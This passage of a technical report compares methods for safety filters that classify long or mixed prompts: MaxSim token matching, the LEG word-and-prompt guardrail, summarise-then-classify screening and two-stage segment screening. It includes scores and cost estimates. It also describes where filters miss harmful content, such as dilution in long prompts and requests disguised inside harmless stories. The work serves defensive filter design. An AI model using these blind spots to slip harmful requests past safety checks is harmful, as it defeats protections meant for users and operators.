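A system can also skip pooling and keep all the token vectors. ColBERT, the best-known search model of this kind, gives every token of the query and of the document its own vector. Its score, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sets out, is called MaxSim:

score(q, d) = max(q₁ · dⱼ) + max(q₂ · dⱼ) + … + max(qₘ · dⱼ)

Here q₁ to qₘ are the query's token vectors, and each maximum is taken over all the document's token vectors dⱼ. The score is the sum of the query tokens' similarities to their closest matches.

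A safety filter would use a stored unsafe example as the query and the user's prompt as the document. If the stored example is the insulting line, each of its 20 tokens has a perfect match in the itinerary, giving the highest possible score of 20. Adding more travel plans can't lower this score, because it counts only the best match for each token. Under the earlier averaging model, the itinerary's single vector had a similarity of only 0.29 with the line. In practice, the travel plans would change the line's token vectors somewhat, because the encoder reads everything together.

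MaxSim doesn't require the matches to come from the same part of the prompt. "Worthless" could match a remark about a rail pass, "sister" a note about who shares a room, and "message" a reminder to text the hotel. A long harmless prompt therefore has more chances to match an unsafe example by accident, so false alarms increase with length, as they do with the maximum rule for segments.

*Simple Linear Corrections for Compression in Late Interaction* (2026) identifies storage as the main burden for search engines, which have to keep a vector for every token of every document. Some systems save space by discarding token vectors that seem unimportant, but a filter that did this to prompts might discard the tokens it is looking for. A filter can delete a prompt's vectors after classifying it, so its main burden is the computation needed for matching. Comparing every token of a 6,000-token prompt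 with every token of 1,000 stored 20-token examples takes 120 million dot products, compared with 1,000 if the prompt and each example have a single vector.

Models with one vector per token look promising for finding passages. *PyLate* (2025) credits them with handling long texts much better, and one of them found far more of the matches on the LIMIT profiles than any single-vector encoder did. In the comparison above, the model of this type did best on the COVID task but scored only 16.1 on insurance. Late chunking didn't help it, which the researchers attribute to its token vectors learning very local features. If so, it would be good at spotting a slur and poor at recognising a moderation request. All of this evidence comes from search, and none of these studies tested mixed safety prompts.

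### Labels for words as well as prompts

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a guardrail called LEG that classifies both individual tokens and the whole prompt. A shared encoder produces a vector for each token, and a linear classifier labels each token as safe or unsafe. Attention pooling combines the token vectors into one, which a second linear classifier uses to classify the prompt. The three versions of LEG have 22, 86 and 304 million parameters.

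Training needs labels for individual words, which safety datasets don't have. Islam and Surdeanu had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write them. For each training prompt, they asked the model why the prompt was safe and then why it was unsafe, so one question always had a false premise. If the model rejected the false premise and accepted the true one, they kept the words that it listed both times. Otherwise they trained on the prompt's label alone. The method produced word labels for 66%, 67% and 86% of the prompts in their three datasets.

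Two learned numbers, σ₁ and σ₂, balance the jobs in the training objective:

L = L_prompt / 2σ₁² + L_words / 2σ₂² + log σ₁ + log σ₂

Both L terms multiply the usual classification loss by 1 + δ(1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label and γ sets how quickly the extra weight disappears as p rises. For a single word, δ measures how one-sided its use is in the training data. If "kill" appears 90 times in unsafe uses and 10 times in safe ones, δ is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. With γ = 2, an unsafe "kill" that the model gets wrong (p = 0.3) counts 1.39 times as much as usual. In "How to kill a computer process?", "kill" is labeled safe, contrary to its usual use, so δ is 0 and the ordinary loss applies. The extra weighting improved scores in 22 of 36 comparisons, not many more than the 18 expected by chance.

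The next table gives F1 scores for the unsafe class. The number before each slash is for judging prompts, and the number after it is for picking out unsafe words.

| Training data | Parameters | Aegis-2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-2.0 | 22M | 84.2 / 72.7 | 69.7 / 53.3 | 56.6 / 51.2 |
| Aegis-2.0 | 86M | 86.6 / 77.0 | 75.6 / 60.4 | 67.6 / 59.8 |
| Aegis-2.0 | 304M | 87.5 / 79.6 | 79.0 / 66.7 | 70.0 / 63.2 |
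| WildGuardMix | 22M | 81.6 / 69.5 | 83.3 / 71.2 | 47.6 / 48.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 86M | 82.1 / 74.3 | 86.9 / 73.2 | 55.3 / 58.9 |
| WildGuardMix | 304M | 81.6 / 76.9 | 87.7 / 75.8 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| ToxicChat | 22M | 75.2 / 26.5 | 63.3 / 23.4 | 57.8 / 44.6 |
| ToxicChat | 86M | 78.6 / 45.9 | 66.7 / 33.8 | 68.7 / 60.6 |
| ToxicChat | 304M | 78.0 / 52.8 | 67.5 / 38.1 | 78.6 / 66.0 |

On WildGuardMix, the largest version came close to the score of 88.9 achieved by WildGuard, a guardrail with 7 billion parameters. The largest version took 14.6 milliseconds per prompt on a fast graphics processor, and the smaller versions took about 8. Training with word labels improved prompt classification only for the largest version, which beat the same encoder trained without them in all nine combinations of training and test data, by 0.1 to 8.7 points. With word labels, the 86-million-parameter version did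 better in five combinations and worse in four.

The word scores measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels. Against a person's labels on 50 prompts per dataset, the largest version scored 66.1, 58.4 and 50.4. Its verdict on a prompt does depend on the words it rates unsafe. When Islam and Surdeanu hid the three words it rated most unsafe in each prompt, its prompt F1 on Aegis-2.0 fell from 87.8 to 37.8.

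They also tested whether nearby words could show that a dangerous-sounding word was harmless, using XSTest, a set of prompts such as "how to kill a Python process?" When trained on WildGuardMix, the largest version wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts, and the same encoder without word labels flagged 6.4%. When trained on Aegis-2.0, the rates were 22.0% and 33.6%. The choice of training data affected these rates more than the word labels did.

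For a mixed prompt, the token classifier is more promising than the prompt classifier because it judges each token from a vector that reflects the surrounding text, and it doesn't average the results. The prompt classifier relies on one pooled vector, in which the travel plans could dilute the insulting line. An operator could block a prompt when several neighbouring tokens score as unsafe, but Islam and Surdeanu did not test this rule or any long or mixed prompts.

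### Summarising before classifying

Some users of image generators disguise a forbidden request by surrounding it with a harmless-looking story. In *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Cooper, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2024) used a language model to summarise each prompt and a classifier to judge the summary. They tested two summarisers and two classifiers on 940 prompts, about a tenth of them inappropriate.

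Summaries generally improved the results, much more for GPT-4o as a classifier than for a small encoder trained on the task. GPT-4o improved because it raised fewer false alarms, but it missed more of the inappropriate prompts with summaries than without. The test set had only about 25 inappropriate prompts, all disguised by the same technique, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of prompt.

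The method suits prompts in which the harmful request is the main point and the rest is padding. The itinerary is the opposite case, because a good one-sentence summary would mention twelve days in Portugal and leave out the line about the sister. Asking the summariser to list every request in the prompt might keep the line, but would make the summary longer. Either way, a generative model has to run on every prompt, which removes much of the speed advantage of a small filter.

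### Screening segments, then reading the whole prompt

A filter can also use segment scores only to decide which prompts need a closer look. A small classifier scores every segment, and if any score exceeds the threshold, a stronger model reads the whole prompt and classifies it. The infection study recommends a similar process, in which the language model screens cases first and specialists review the ones it flags. The model took 5 minutes per case, and the specialists took 75 minutes.

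Suppose the segment classifier flags 95% of unsafe prompts and 35% of harmless ones, and the stronger model then confirms 90% of the unsafe prompts it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the combined filter catches 85.5% of unsafe prompts and blocks 3.5% of harmless ones. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts are unsafe, the stronger model reads about 3,560 of the 10,000. If it costs 30 times as much per prompt as the segment classifier, the combined filter costs about 40% as much as having the stronger model read everything.

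The full reading is the weak point because the stronger model faces the same dilution that the segments were meant to avoid. The guardrails that Chen and colleagues tested caught only about a quarter of the unsafe passages in 32,768-word texts. If the stronger model performed as well as they did, the filter would catch about 24% of unsafe prompts. It would make more sense to show the stronger model the flagged segment and ask whether the rest of the prompt makes it harmless. Screening also can't help with the shop contract, since no page scores high enough to trigger the full reading.

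Chen and colleagues tested only the reverse order, with the full reading first and the segments second. That order can add flags but not remove them, so it reduces misses but keeps every false alarm from the full reading.

### What each remedy keeps and costs

| Method | What it keeps | Main cost | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate segments | each passage's own signal | somewhat more tokens to encode | planted unsafe passages |
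| Late chunking | each passage, coloured by its surroundings | one pass over the whole text | search only |
| Context written by a language model | each passage and a note on the rest | a generative model run for every segment | search only |
| One vector per token | every token, but not whether matches belong together | many more comparisons | search only |
| Word and prompt labels | every token in context, and a verdict on the whole | word labels for training | safety prompts, none long or mixed |
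| Summary first | the main point | a generative model run for every prompt | disguised image prompts |
| Segments, then full reading | each passage, and the context of flagged ones | a stronger model for flagged prompts | only in reverse order |

Attention sharpening, which also processes the whole text together, raised recall on planted passages, but by less than cutting the text into segments did. Tests with planted passages can't measure how well a method uses context, because the filler never changes what the passage means. A better test would use pairs of long prompts that contain the same passage, such as a threat in a chapter of a novel and the same threat in a letter the user wants to send. A filter would have to pass the chapter and block the letter.
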